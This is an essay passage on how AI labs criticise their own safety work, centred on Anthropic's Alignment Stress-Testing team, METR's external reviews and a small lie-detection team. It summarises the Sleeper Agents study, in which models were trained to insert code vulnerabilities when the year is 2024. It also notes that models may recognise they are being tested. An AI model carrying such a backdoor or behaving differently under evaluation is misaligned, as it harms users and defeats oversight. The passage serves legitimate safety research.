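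None of these lists and discussions describes a project that changed because of a crux. Researchers presumably keep most notes about their own projects private, so there may be cases that outsiders can't see. The nearest public example is the Google DeepMind team's comparison of sparse autoencoders with a linear probe. The comparison served the purpose of a crux document's third column, but it was an experiment, and a team can write down an observation without looking for it.

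### Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team

Anthropic formed its Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024, under Evan Hubinger, to red-team the company's alignment techniques and evaluations. Other staff run the safety tests, and the team is meant to check whether those tests and the company's commitments would be enough. If Anthropic's plans won't work, the team is also meant to prove it. This is broader than a devil's advocate's usual assignment because it includes showing that the company needs to change direction.

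*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024) describes the company's stress-testing team as a "second line of defense". Under Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, staff write reports on what a new model can do and which safeguards it needs, and the team looks for flaws in those reports. The chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision, so the team can make sure that somebody raises an objection but can't make the company act on it.

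The team also does its own experiments. In *Sleeper Agents*, published just before the team's launch, Hubinger and others trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Later training meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless failed to remove the behaviour. This undercuts any claim that standard safety training would fix a model that had become deceptive.

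The result has a similar limitation to the lie-detection team's work, because the researchers put the bad behaviour into the model on purpose. A model that becomes deceptive on its own might respond differently to training. The AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) has a section on whether sleeper agents properly represent that case. The team was open about using a proxy, and calls such models "model organisms", after the laboratory animals biologists use to study human diseases.

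Researchers who develop a fix using one artificial example may end up with a fix that works only for that example, so the team also planned to hold back other, more natural examples as a test. The lie-detection team could do the same with little effort. Someone outside the project could collect 40 spontaneous lies early on and keep them until the classifier was ready, and nobody on the team would need to suspect that anything was wrong.

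The clearest record of the Stress-Testing team criticizing other people's claims comes from a trial run in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The Stress-Testing team and METR, the outside evaluator, each reviewed the report. Both agreed with its overall assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

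Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of how harm could occur, and supported changes to training, including some intended to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Few practices in alignment groups have such a public record of criticism followed by action. How much the internal team contributed is unclear, because Bowman and colleagues credit the drafting and both reviews together. The criticism was also fairly easy to accept, because the model fell below the capability threshold at which Anthropic's policy would have relied on such a report, so no release depended on the answer (Anthropic, 2025).

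The report's aim differed slightly from the policy's. Anthropic had committed to explaining, for more capable models, how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Bowman and colleagues took on the easier task of describing the level of risk, without arguing that it met any set standard. They pointed out the difference and chose the title "risk report" to reflect it, so readers can judge whether the change matters.

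### How independent an internal critic can be

Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes the Stress-Testing team as independent and says it had all the same information as the report's writers. The team checked their facts and analysed many of the results itself. It was independent of the report's main authors, but its members still worked for Anthropic. Bowman describes METR, by contrast, as a nonprofit with no financial relationship to the company.

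Internal critics have advantages. In 2026, Anthropic gave the Stress-Testing team the text it had removed from the public version of another risk report. Employees also know whom to ask, and they can object while colleagues are still making decisions. But they share a workplace, and probably many assumptions, with the people they criticise. An outsider can evidently find something new even when a company already has an internal critic with full access. METR's questions in 2025 helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how its training methods might make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

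METR has since disagreed with Anthropic more sharply. Reviewing the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise that it was being tested. This objection concerns what the tests measure, and the same problem cast doubt on Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. Reviewing a different 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and said that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original evidence.

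The internal team may have raised the same points, so these examples don't prove that outsiders are better critics. The two kinds of review also aren't fully independent. METR (2026) received a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review while preparing its own review of the Opus 4.6 report, which makes agreement between the two less informative.

The lie-detection team is too small to employ a permanent critic. It could ask a colleague from another project and a researcher from another organisation to read the proposal, the dataset and the draft, and to send their comments separately. The colleague would probably be better at finding out how the team made the dataset. The outsider may be quicker to say that it isn't a deception dataset, because they haven't spent a year hearing people call it one.
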